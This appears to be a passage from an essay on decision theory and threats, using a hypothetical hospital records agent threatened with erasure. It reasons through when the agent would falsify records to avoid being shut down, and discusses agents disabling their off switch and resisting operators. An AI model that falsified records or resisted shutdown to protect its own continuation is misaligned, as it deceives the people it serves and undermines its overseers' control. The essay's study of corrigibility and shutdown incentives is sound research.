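Even an agent that is sure to survive may be unable to build a reputation. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) shows why, using the example of a company with a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

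Fighting the first few competitors seems sensible for the chain if it frightens off the rest. If three price wars kept everyone out of the other 17 towns, the chain would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing the market everywhere. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share. The last competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter anyone, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

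Selten called the result of this argument a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible. His working paper *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) suggested that explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

The argument applies to threats if the target replaces the chain and refusing replaces fighting. It requires a known last period, though, and the agent in the running example doesn't have one. The hospital could create one by announcing a date for retiring the server.

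Suppose everyone knows that the agent's life will end after 16 periods. In each period a different person could demand 5, with a 50% chance of erasing the agent if it refuses, and nobody makes a threat they expect to fail. In the last ten periods the agent has less than 10 to lose, so it would refuse, and nobody threatens it. The agent is therefore hardest to threaten at the end of its life, unlike Selten's chain, which is weakest in the last town.

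With 11 periods left, the agent's future is worth about 10.5. Yielding leaves it with 5.5 and refusing is worth 5.2, so someone threatens it and it yields. With 12 to 15 periods left, the payment it will later make reduces the value of its future to less than 10, so it would refuse. With 16 periods left, its future is worth just over 10 even with that payment deducted, so it yields then too.

The agent would do better if refusing the first demand could deter the second threatener. Refusing would then be worth about 7.4, compared with 5.1 for yielding. But the second threatener knows that the agent will be choosing between 5.5 and 5.2 when his turn comes, whatever it did earlier. He will therefore threaten it anyway, which makes refusing the first demand slightly worse than yielding.

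### How a little doubt restores reputation

In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a reputation for fighting can deter competitors if they are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Suppose there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary chain can then gain by imitating a chain of that kind.

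With two towns left, say the competitors put this chance at 30%. If an ordinary chain never fought in the first of the two towns, a price war there would prove that the chain was the fighting kind, and the last competitor would stay out. An ordinary chain would then want to fight, because it would get 0 in the first town and 5 in the last, instead of 2 in each. But if ordinary chains always fought in the first town, the last competitor would learn nothing from a price war there. It would still think there was only a 30% chance of a fight, and would enter.

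So an ordinary chain fights with probability 3/7, the probability at which a price war raises the last competitor's estimate from 30% to 50%. At 50%, entering and staying out are equally good for that competitor. If the first competitor enters, the chance of a price war in the first of the two towns is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%. This is above 50%, so the first competitor stays out.

When one town is left, a competitor stays out only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the chain always fights. The chance needed halves with each additional town left, to 25% with two and about one in a thousand with ten. If everyone starts out thinking the chance is 1%, competitors stay out of the first 14 of the 20 towns, and the chain doesn't have to fight any price wars there.

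Others have questioned the backward reasoning. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player in such a game should assign a probability to every later move and then choose as if it were making the decision alone. With Selten's numbers, a price war costs the chain 2, and each later competitor kept out gains it 3. With one town to come, the chain should fight only if this raises the chance of keeping the competitor out by more than about 67 percentage points. With ten towns to come, an increase of 7 percentage points in each is enough. Trockel (1986) considered the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate.

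Doubt could help the records agent in the same way. If a few copies of the software had a fixed rule against falsifying records, and nobody outside could tell which, an ordinary copy with 16 periods left might refuse in the hope of being mistaken for one of them. It could get up to 7.4 instead of 5.1 if its refusal deterred the second threatener.

But an ordinary copy has no reason to imitate the fixed rule if the first threatener is certain to erase it for refusing, because it would get 0. Only the copies with the fixed rule would refuse him. If they make up 1% of the total, he has a 99% chance of getting what he wants, so he will hardly be deterred. A chain can lose money in several price wars and still benefit from its reputation for years, so a small doubt can have a large effect. When destruction is certain, the doubt has to be large enough to deter threateners by itself.

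### Evidence from kidnappings

Governments and families have faced repeated demands from kidnappers for centuries, and researchers have tried to measure whether paying leads to more demands. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries that differ in how often kidnappers win concessions. According to Jenkins, the groups were the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The researchers used a statistical model to look for dates when the rate of kidnapping changed.

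They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler said that a country that gets one hostage back by giving in can expect to lose about one more.

If giving in always brought the records agent another demand of 5 ten periods later, and it kept giving in, its total loss from the first demand onward would be about 52. It should then refuse if the threat has a 50% chance of being carried out.

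Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, found a similar effect with different methods. They studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and territories between 1978 and 2005, and combined the numbers of incidents, deaths and hostages into an index for each country and year. About a third of the incidents led to negotiations. When a country's negotiation rate rose by 1%, the index rose by about 0.7%, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

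Surprisingly, the effect was about half as large when Arin and colleagues counted only the negotiations in which terrorists got at least part of what they wanted. The researchers speculate that a failed negotiation leaves terrorists both hopeful and more determined. If so, an agent that intends to refuse should do so without negotiating first. The effect also varied widely by country. In monthly data, the index rose after negotiation increased in Iraq and Lebanon but fell after it increased in Colombia.

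Other studies find no sign that refusing protects a country's own citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) collected the cases of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most, with 225. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain, which also refuses, 137. A 2015 report by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins reviews, found that nationality doesn't seem to influence whom jihadist groups kidnap. They often take whoever is in the wrong place, and a country's reputation can't deter them if they don't know whom they are taking.

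These findings conflict less than they appear to. A simple count can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid, and it doesn't adjust for how many citizens of each country were living in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but their result could partly reflect other changes, such as the spread of al-Qaeda's kidnappers into former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. The groups they compared also differ less than their governments' policies suggest. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of the American cases in 2001–2013 and in 23.8% of the cases involving citizens of countries that reportedly pay.

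Jenkins's own cases from around 1970 show that the results of yielding or refusing depend heavily on what the kidnappers want. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, so giving in seems to have led to larger demands as well as more of them. The rule above, which keeps c constant, would underestimate how much an agent loses by yielding to such people. Uruguay refused, but its guerrillas went on kidnapping, often for publicity and without making any demand. When Argentina's government refused, guerrillas turned to companies, which paid millions. Kidnappings declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, Jenkins thinks mainly because the governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally.

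Payments can also increase violence without affecting anyone's reputation, because they give the threatener more resources. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who compared two jihadist groups in West Africa over the 90 days after ransom payments to one of them. They found that attacks were more numerous or more intense after two payments. Two cases are very few, and the study counted attacks in general, not kidnappings.

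Some governments have tried to make refusal easier by preventing families from paying. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), a survey chapter, concludes that limiting what families can pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how many hostages die. Jenkins is more doubtful that such limits reduce kidnapping, because bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect.

In nearly all of these cases, the government that refuses survives and the hostage bears the risk. New America found that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. Hostility towards Britain and the United States may explain part of the gap. A government can accept such losses and still benefit if later kidnappers leave its citizens alone. The records agent is in both positions, because it decides whether to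 refuse and also bears the risk.

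## Choosing to refuse before any threat is made

A reputation for refusing depends on refusals that other people have seen, so it can't help an agent that is destroyed the first time it refuses. But a threatener may not need to see a refusal if he can predict it. The man with access to the server could read the agent's code, or threaten a copy of it on his own computer and watch what it does. If he finds that it always refuses, and he would lose something by carrying out the threat after a refusal, he has no reason to make it.

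### Comparing the two policies

Suppose the agent must choose between always yielding and always refusing before anyone has threatened it, and everyone can see its choice. If it yields, someone will threaten it with probability τ and it will lose c, so it loses τc on average. If it refuses, only an unconditional threatener will threaten it, since he threatens and punishes people whether or not he knows that they refuse. Let ε be the probability that the agent meets one. He will erase it, so refusing loses εV on average. A policy of refusal is better when:

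εV < τc

With V = 100, c = 5 and τ = 50%, an agent that yields loses 2.5 on average, so refusing is better if ε is below 2.5%. If the threat were a penalty of 10 instead of erasure, refusing would be better if ε were below 25%.

Unconditional threateners also threaten agents that yield, so ε is part of τ. Dividing both sides by τV gives:

ε/τ < c/V

The right-hand side is the critical risk, which is 5% here. An agent that has already received a threat compares the critical risk with the probability that the threatener will carry it out. An agent choosing a policy in advance compares it with the proportion of threateners who would threaten even a known refuser. Suppose a man always carries out his threats but only threatens agents that he expects to yield. An agent he has already threatened does better to yield, but the possibility of meeting him is a reason to adopt a known policy of refusal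 in advance, because he would then not make the threat.

| Threatened loss | Refusal is the better policy when ε is below | Share of threateners |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 25% | 50% |
| Erasure, discount factor 0.99 (V = 100) | 2.5% | 5% |
| Erasure, discount factor 0.999 (V = 1,000) | 0.25% | 0.5% |

High stakes make a policy of refusal harder to justify because they raise the loss when the policy fails but not the benefit when it works. The benefit is only that the agent avoids a demand of 5. In the last row, one unconditional threatener in every 200 is enough to cancel this benefit. Besides fanatics, ε includes anyone who enjoys erasing things or who mistakes the agent for one that yields.

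The result changes if threateners demand more from agents with more to lose. If the man wants half of the agent's utility in every period, the agent loses 25 on average by yielding when V = 100, and 250 when V = 1,000. Refusing is then better whenever ε is below 25%, however patient the agent is. A policy of refusal is therefore much easier to justify when the threatener wants a lifetime of service than when he wants one favour.

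If ε is 1%, the agent can expect 99 from refusing and 97.5 from yielding, so it would give up to 1.5 to acquire a policy of refusing. But announcing the policy is not enough. If a threatener comes anyway, the agent must choose between 95 for yielding and 0 for refusing, and it will yield if it considers only what each act would cause. Anyone who can predict the agent can foresee this. So the agent needs either a mechanism that removes the choice or a reason to refuse that still holds after the threat is made. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether such a reason could exist.

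### A rational disposition and an irrational act

In a story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that will destroy the island unless he regularly dials a secret number, so killing him would not help. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to set it off. He only has to leave the slave a life just worth living, the same limit we found for a maximiser of lifetime utility facing a threat that would certainly be carried out.

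The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer". His master can see the change and knows that he would only harm himself by making another threat. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die.

Parfit uses the story to test the view that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. His argument goes like this:

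1. It was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because this would almost certainly free him and there was little risk of another threat.
2. We can assume that he could do this only by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats.
3. When his master demands the coconut, he knows that refusing will be disastrous for him and better for nobody.
4. It is irrational to do something that one knows will be disastrous for oneself and better for nobody.
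5. So his refusal is irrational, even though it was rational for him to acquire the disposition and the belief that led to it.

In Parfit's view, the man need not be irrational, since he is acting on a belief he had good reason to acquire. But a belief's usefulness doesn't make it true. The belief that one should ignore disastrous threats is false if the self-interest view is correct. And if that view is mistaken, the fact that it implies one should acquire the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

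Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The records agent with an ε of 1% is in the same position as the slave. Choosing the policy raises its expected utility from 97.5 to 99, but if it then meets an unconditional threatener, following the policy lowers its utility from 95 to 0.

### Gauthier's defence of refusal

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the fourth premise. He was mainly interested in promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people would both gain if they both kept an agreement, but each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. If others can tell that you will break your word, they won't make agreements with you. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier concluded that people should accept "constrained maximization", a theory on which they keep mutually beneficial agreements of this kind and maximise their own utility in other situations. He thought this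 theory was correct, not merely useful to believe.

Gauthier applied the same reasoning to threats. He held that the aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible, and that we should use this aim to judge dispositions, then judge an act by the disposition it comes from. Becoming a threat-ignorer was the slave's best prospect, so Gauthier concluded that the slave acts rationally when he refuses to hand over the coconut, and commented "We are unmoved" on the slave's death.

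Gauthier later weakened his view slightly. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes the revised principle: acting on a disposition is rational only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. The slave loses that reason when he hears the fatal threat, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had once saved the slave's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The slave could give up the coconut and soon be free, but the revised principle implies that he should refuse and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm overall.

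Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of the act. But then the principle would no longer support keeping a promise one could secretly break, which was the kind of case he most wanted to explain.

Parfit also objects that a useful disposition can lead to absurd acts. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now pointless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This doesn't help convince the robber, who has already seen him take the drug. Yet on Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it results from a disposition that is good for the man to have.

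This objection is serious for the general principle but less serious for refusing threats, because a drug that left the manuscripts alone would have deterred the robber just as well, whereas a threatener is deterred by the prediction that the agent will refuse. Parfit's answer is that the agent's disposition protects it, but the protection has already failed by the time the agent has to act on that disposition, so the act is only an unwelcome side effect of a useful disposition.

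### The moment after deterrence fails

The philosopher Gregory Kavka found the same difficulty for the party making the threat. In his "deterrence dilemma", which MacIntosh (1991) discusses in *Retaliation Rationalized*, you lead a nuclear power and want to minimise harm to everyone. Your enemy will probably attack unless you sincerely intend to retaliate, so forming that intention reduces the expected harm. But if he attacks anyway, retaliating will only kill more people.

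Kavka thought you would be irrational in some way whatever you did. If you don't form the intention to retaliate, you invite an attack that you could probably have prevented. If you form it and retaliate, you do something pointless and terrible. If you form it and then hold back, you fail to act on an intention that it was rational to have. He also doubted that a rational person could simply decide to form the intention, knowing that it would be irrational to carry out.

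Gauthier reasoned that no one can rationally intend an irrational act. Since it is rational to intend to retaliate, he concluded that retaliating must be rational too. The philosopher Mark Vorobej used the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that the best disposition to have before an attack is one that leads to retaliation, but that the best one to have afterwards does not. So even if we judge acts by dispositions, as Gauthier wanted, retaliating is irrational, and by Gauthier's own principle it is irrational to intend it.

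In a later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. The records agent also has this problem. Before any threat, refusal is its best policy, worth 99. Once the unconditional threatener has arrived, the policy has no further deterrent effect, and switching to yielding would give the agent 95 instead of 0. If the agent can reconsider, it will switch, and a threatener who can foresee this will not be deterred.

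Gauthier changed his theory in 1994, in *Assure and Threaten*. According to MacIntosh, the new version allows you to form an intention only if you expect that acting on it will leave you better off than if you had never formed it. Many promises pass this test, because if your partner cooperates in return for your promise to do the same, you still gain after keeping your word. An intention to retaliate fails the test, because carrying it out leaves you worse off than if you had never formed it. A policy of refusing even when erasure is certain seems to fail for the same reason, since an agent that had to act on it would get 0 instead of the 95 it would have had without the policy.

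MacIntosh finds it strange that a leader's strong wish to prevent harm should leave him unable to deter an attack. He argues that it can be rational to change what one wants. If the leader came to want retaliation for its own sake, carrying it out would serve his new preferences, and he would have no reason to change his mind after an attack. To do the same, the records agent would have to rewrite its own utility function so that it no longer cared only about its lifetime utility.

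### Functional decision theory on blackmail

A more recent theory would allow the agent to keep its goals and still refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this theory with two older ones. In causal decision theory, an agent considers what each act would cause. In evidential decision theory, it considers how good the news would be if it learned that it had done the act. In functional decision theory, it treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever that function, or an accurate model of it, affects the world.

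Suppose two people on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048 on calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336. An agent and a good predictor's model of it are related in the same way. An agent that imagines reaching a different decision should therefore imagine that the predictor made a different prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information harmful to both her and her victim, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. This is much like the script that erases the records agent at midnight, except that the blackmailer has first checked that her threat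 will work.

If the victim follows causal decision theory when she receives the letter, she reasons that the program is already running, so she will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and she pays. She also pays if she follows evidential decision theory. If she follows functional decision theory, she compares what would happen under each possible output of her decision function. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer predicts this and never runs the program, so no letter comes and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

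The theory also answers the reversion problem. When the victim considers becoming someone who pays, she has to imagine that the blackmailer would have predicted this too. The change therefore looks just as bad after the letter has arrived as it did before, and she needs no drug or binding mechanism. Causal decision theory, by contrast, recommends paying in a similar case but also recommends building agents that would refuse, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out. The paper suggests resolving this conflict by choosing the best policy and then following it, whatever one has since observed.

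The blackmailer doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Refusing then loses $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the victim refuses even when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, but this seems to be a slip, because the average loss would then be only $110.)

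The break-even error rate, 0.1%, is the victim's critical risk. A maximiser of lifetime utility that followed functional decision theory would therefore refuse to falsify the records if the man never threatened anyone he expected to refuse and mistook refusers for yielders less than 5% of the time.

### Judging the policy or the act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls some of these recommendations insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He accepts that people who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but argues that you have already received the demand, so you can no longer avoid being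 blackmailed.

A natural reply is that we should assess the policy, not the act. Imagine 10,000 records agents that are known to yield and 10,000 that are known to refuse, with τ at 50% and ε at 1%. Of those that yield, 5,000 receive a threat and lose 5 each, a total of 25,000. Of those that refuse, 100 receive a threat and lose 100 each, a total of 10,000. The refusers do better as a group, but among agents that have received a threat, those that yield have 95 each and those that refuse have nothing.

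Schwarz accepts that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed functional decision theory, but he doesn't think this is the right test. In reply to a reader, he suggested comparing the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He admitted that he could not prove his test was better. Defenders of functional decision theory can't prove the opposite either, since they would have to assume that an agent's choice should take account of threats that nobody made.

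One defence of refusing is that you might be a simulation. If the blackmailer predicts your choice by simulating you in detail, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, in which case your refusal will stop her from threatening the real you. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real. The argument is also weak for an agent that maximises lifetime utility and counts only its current run. Such an agent gains nothing by protecting the original if it is the simulation, and it gains by yielding if it is the original. For the argument to work, the agent would need to count the original's future as its own.

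It is also unclear whether refusers do better overall. *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, another of Schwarz's essays, starts from a puzzle in which someone puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she has predicted that you will leave a second box containing $1,000. People disposed to leave the $1,000 usually get the $1,000,000. Schwarz then imagines a reversed case, in which someone else fills the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original puzzle. There, people disposed to leave the $1,000 miss out on the $1,000,000.

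Suppose the hospital wants to be able to control its systems, so it tests each one before installing it and scraps any that would refuse an order under threat of erasure. A policy of refusal would then end the records agent's life before any blackmailer appeared.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem. They exclude cases in which someone punishes the agent for its behaviour in a different problem, though they admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks the notion has been tailored to suit the theory. But a designer who wants an agent to do well has to consider the hospital's test whether or not it is fair.

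A technical difficulty is that the agent has to imagine its decision function giving an output that it does not give. This is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement of this kind, so it is unclear what the agent should conclude about the blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an open problem. It matters little in a thought experiment that specifies exactly how the prediction depends on the choice, but a real agent would have to work out for itself whether a threatener has modelled it accurately.

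Schwarz is more sympathetic to binding. He is willing to accept that an ideally rational agent could turn its future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. The automaton would refuse the threat without deciding to. On this view, the records agent could rationally install a lock that prevents anyone, including itself, from altering the records. The lock would protect the agent, but it would not settle whether refusing is rational.

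### When both sides can commit

The threatener can also choose a policy early. Suppose the man commits to threatening every agent and erasing any that refuse. If the agent can see this before it chooses its own policy, it does best to yield. But if the agent has already committed to refusing, and the man can see that, he does best to leave it alone.

This is the basic threat game again, with policies in place of acts, and it still has two stable outcomes. Choosing earlier doesn't determine which one occurs. If the agent commits to refusing and the man commits to erasing it if it refuses, each without seeing the other's choice, he erases the agent and loses k. Parfit noticed this possibility in his island example, where the slave could escape only because his master had foolishly not threatened to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions.

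If each side can predict the other, it may not matter who commits first. The agent wants the man's policy to depend on its own, and the man wants the agent's policy to depend on his. Each therefore has a reason to become an agent whose policy doesn't respond to anyone else's.

The two sides don't risk the same amount, though. With a critical risk of 5%, the agent should hold out only if it is more than 95% sure the man will back down. Suppose the false records are worth 8 to him and erasing the agent would lose him 2. Committing himself is then worthwhile if he thinks the agent is more than 20% likely to yield. So a threat of destruction favours the man in this contest, although the game has the same form for both sides. The agent might still have an advantage if many possible targets could agree to refuse together, since threateners would then expect to fail with all of them.

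### Never giving in to threats

Functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat when the threat depends on a prediction of what the target will do. It doesn't imply "never give in to threats", though people often sum it up that way. An agent that follows the theory would get out of the way of a falling rock, because the rock will fall whatever the agent decides. For the same reason, it would give in to someone who would make the threat regardless of the agent's decision, if it could recognise such a person.

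This gives threateners a reason to appear as unresponsive as rocks. The man can install a script that nobody can argue with, or send a clerk who has no authority to change the terms. Whether the agent should yield depends on why the script exists. If he installed it because he expected agents like this one to yield, a policy of refusal would have kept him from installing it, but if he would have installed it anyway, refusing only gets the agent destroyed. An agent that sees only the script may not be able to tell which is true. At a critical risk of 5%, it should adopt a policy of refusing scripts only if it thinks that fewer than 5% of them would have been installed anyway.

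In 2026, people interested in decision theory argued about whether Iran shows that the slogan is bad advice. Critics of the slogan considered Iran the closest real example of a state that refuses to give in, and thought that decades of sanctions and bombing had left it much worse off than it could have been. Earlier refusals lose some of their effect because American administrations change every four or eight years, and a new one may convince itself that Iran will give way this time. The stance of Iran's leaders also grew out of the revolution and the memory of the 1953 coup, not a policy of deterrence, and conceding could endanger their hold on power. The critics added that Iran's opponents have real interests in its nuclear programme and its allies in the region, so a compromise might be better for both sides than a refusal.

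Others replied that functional decision theory never recommended refusing in such a case, because it recommends refusal only against good predictors who would hold back if they predicted it, and such predictors are rare. The two positions are largely compatible. A new administration that misjudges Iran has the same effect as an unconditional threatener, so the case suggests that ε can be high in world politics. If the United States would impose some of its sanctions for its own security however it expected Iran to respond, a reputation for refusing can't deter those sanctions.

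Iran is weaker evidence against refusal in general, because nobody knows how many more demands it would have faced if it had given in to the earlier ones. Iran has also survived its punishments so far. Because the records agent would not survive its punishment, it needs much better predictors than Iran does before a policy of refusal makes sense.

### Yielding at random

The agent can reduce its losses to unconditional threateners by sometimes yielding. Suppose it yields with probability y, and the threatener punishes every refusal. He gains g when it yields and loses k when it refuses, so on average a threat brings him:

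yg − (1 − y)k

This is below zero, and the threat isn't worth making, when:

y < k/(g + k)

If g and k are equal, the agent can yield just under half the time and still deter anyone who makes threats only when they expect to gain. When it meets an unconditional threatener, it loses 5 about half the time and 100 otherwise, which averages about 52.5, compared with 100 if it always refused. With τ at 50%, this policy is better than always yielding if ε is below about 4.8%, while always refusing is better than always yielding only if ε is below 2.5%.

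| Threatener's gain and loss | Agent yields just under | Average loss to an unconditional threatener | Better than always yielding when ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 9k | 10% | 90.5 | 2.8% |
| g = k | 50% | 52.5 | 4.8% |
| k = 9g | 90% | 14.5 | 17% |

The same method can discourage unfair offers. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If you think $5 each is fair and the proposer offers you $4, you can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an even split. You still get $4 most of the time.

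Random yielding helps most when punishing would hurt the threatener badly, as in the last row of the table, and much less when an operator can easily replace the agent. If the records are worth 8 to her and she loses 2 by replacing the agent, the agent can yield at most 20% of the time and still deter her, and it loses about 81 on average if she turns out to be unconditional. If she would gain by replacing the agent after it refuses, k is negative and no probability of yielding will deter her.

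The agent also has to estimate g and k, and a threatener has an incentive to mislead it. Suppose it believes they are equal and yields 49% of the time. If g is actually 10% larger than k, threatening it is profitable. The agent could leave a margin for error by yielding only 40% of the time, which deters anyone whose gain is less than one and a half times his loss. However, this raises its average loss to an unconditional threatener to 62.

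The agent must also make its random choice in a way that nobody can predict. If the man could run a copy of the agent and see what it would choose, he would threaten it only when it was going to yield. If he makes the threat and the random choice is to refuse, the agent has to pick between 95 and 0, just as it would under a policy of always refusing. It would then want to randomise again, and if he can foresee that it will keep doing so until it yields, the policy won't deter him.

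## Designs that weaken the force of a shutdown threat

An agent with a policy of refusal would still lose 100 if the threatener carried out the threat. Its designers could instead change what it values, so that it would lose less, or nothing, by being destroyed.

### Short horizons

The simplest change is to make the agent count only the next few periods. If the records agent counts five periods, starting with this one, its future is worth 4.9. A demand of 5 is more than that, so the agent refuses even if the man is certain to erase it. If it counts ten periods, its future is worth 9.6 and the critical risk is 52%.

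A short horizon also gives the agent less reason to resist its operators. An agent that counts its whole future would give up nearly 50 units of utility to remove a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, but one that counts the next five periods would give up only about 0.1.

This protection is weak against demands for payment in instalments. Suppose the man asks for 0.5 in each of the next ten periods, which adds up to about 4.8. The agent with the five-period horizon would lose half of the future it cares about by yielding and all of it by being erased, so it yields if the threat is more than 50% likely to be carried out. If refusal is certain to bring erasure, the agent will hand over nearly everything it produces in each period, as a patient agent would.

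A limited horizon also makes the agent worse at its job. Suppose that checking the backup system would take 3 units of its utility now and save 20 units ten periods later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the saving is worth about 18 units today, but it lies beyond the agent's horizon, so the agent skips the check. The hospital could reward the agent immediately for checking, but the hospital would then have to work out which long-term projects are worthwhile, and it may have installed the agent to do that.

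### Paying the agent for its own shutdown

Another approach, called utility indifference, keeps the agent's long horizon but compensates it for shutdown. When the agent shuts down, its utility function adds the utility the agent would have expected from staying on. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, traces the idea to Stuart Armstrong.

For the records agent, the credit is 100. It gets 100 if it refuses to falsify the records, whether or not the man erases it, and 95 if it yields. So it refuses, however believable the threat is.

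Any credit above 95 defeats this particular threat, so the credit doesn't have to be exactly right. At 90, the agent has 10 to lose and yields if the execution probability is above 50%. But if the credit is above 100, the agent prefers to be erased. At 103, it would give up as much as 3 to make that happen.

Carey shows that even an exact credit can leave the agent with a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the agent could use the switch's circuits as extra memory and gain 0.1 in utility. It expects 100 with the switch in place, pressed or not, and 100.1 without it, so it takes the switch apart. If dismantling the switch lowered its utility by 0.1 instead, it would leave the switch alone. Its good behaviour therefore depends on a tiny difference that the designers may not know about. For the same reason, it has no motive to include off switches in other programs it builds.

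The designers could adjust the credit so that the agent is exactly indifferent between keeping the switch and removing it, but its utility function would then not determine which it does. Carey considers letting the human break such ties, but the agent would then have to defer to the human whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, leaving little point in letting it act on its own.

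### Treating a shutdown request as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a reason to want a working off switch. The agent tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can carry out a plan at once, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

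Suppose the agent wants to merge two sets of hospital records. It thinks the merger has a 90% chance of being worth 100 to the hospital and a 10% chance of doing 300 worth of damage. If it merges them at once, the expected value is 90 − 30 = 60, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If the operator knows whether the merger would help or do damage, she will allow it only if it would help, so leaving her in control has an expected value of 90, which is 30 more than merging at once.

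Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent in this game never loses by waiting if the human is rational, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the plan is good. The gain comes from what the human knows, so it disappears when the agent is certain about the plan. It also shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If the operator blocked more than a third of good mergers, the agent would do better to go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

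This design depends on the person at the switch deciding based on whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such a person with a bolt of lightning, which is as likely to strike a useful machine as a harmful one. If shutdown is random in this way, waiting never beats the better of the machine's other two options.

An extortionist is much more like the lightning. The man with access to the server will erase the agent if it refuses to falsify the records, whether its work is good or bad for the hospital. His threat is evidence that he wants false records, but not evidence about whether the hospital would be better off without the agent, so the agent counts erasure as a loss. If its future work is worth 100 to the hospital and one set of false records would do damage worth 5, the agent yields to a threat that is certain to be carried out, as a maximiser of lifetime utility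 would. It would refuse if the hospital could install an equally good system at once, because the hospital would then lose nothing from the erasure.

A threat from the operator is harder to interpret. If she asks the agent to shut down, that is good evidence that its work is doing harm. A threat to shut it down unless it falsifies the records is much weaker evidence of harm, because she is evidently willing to keep it running. Her demand may also be evidence that false records would benefit her. An agent built to maximise her utility might comply for that reason, rather than to avoid shutdown, and the design would then make it obey the person who is misusing it.

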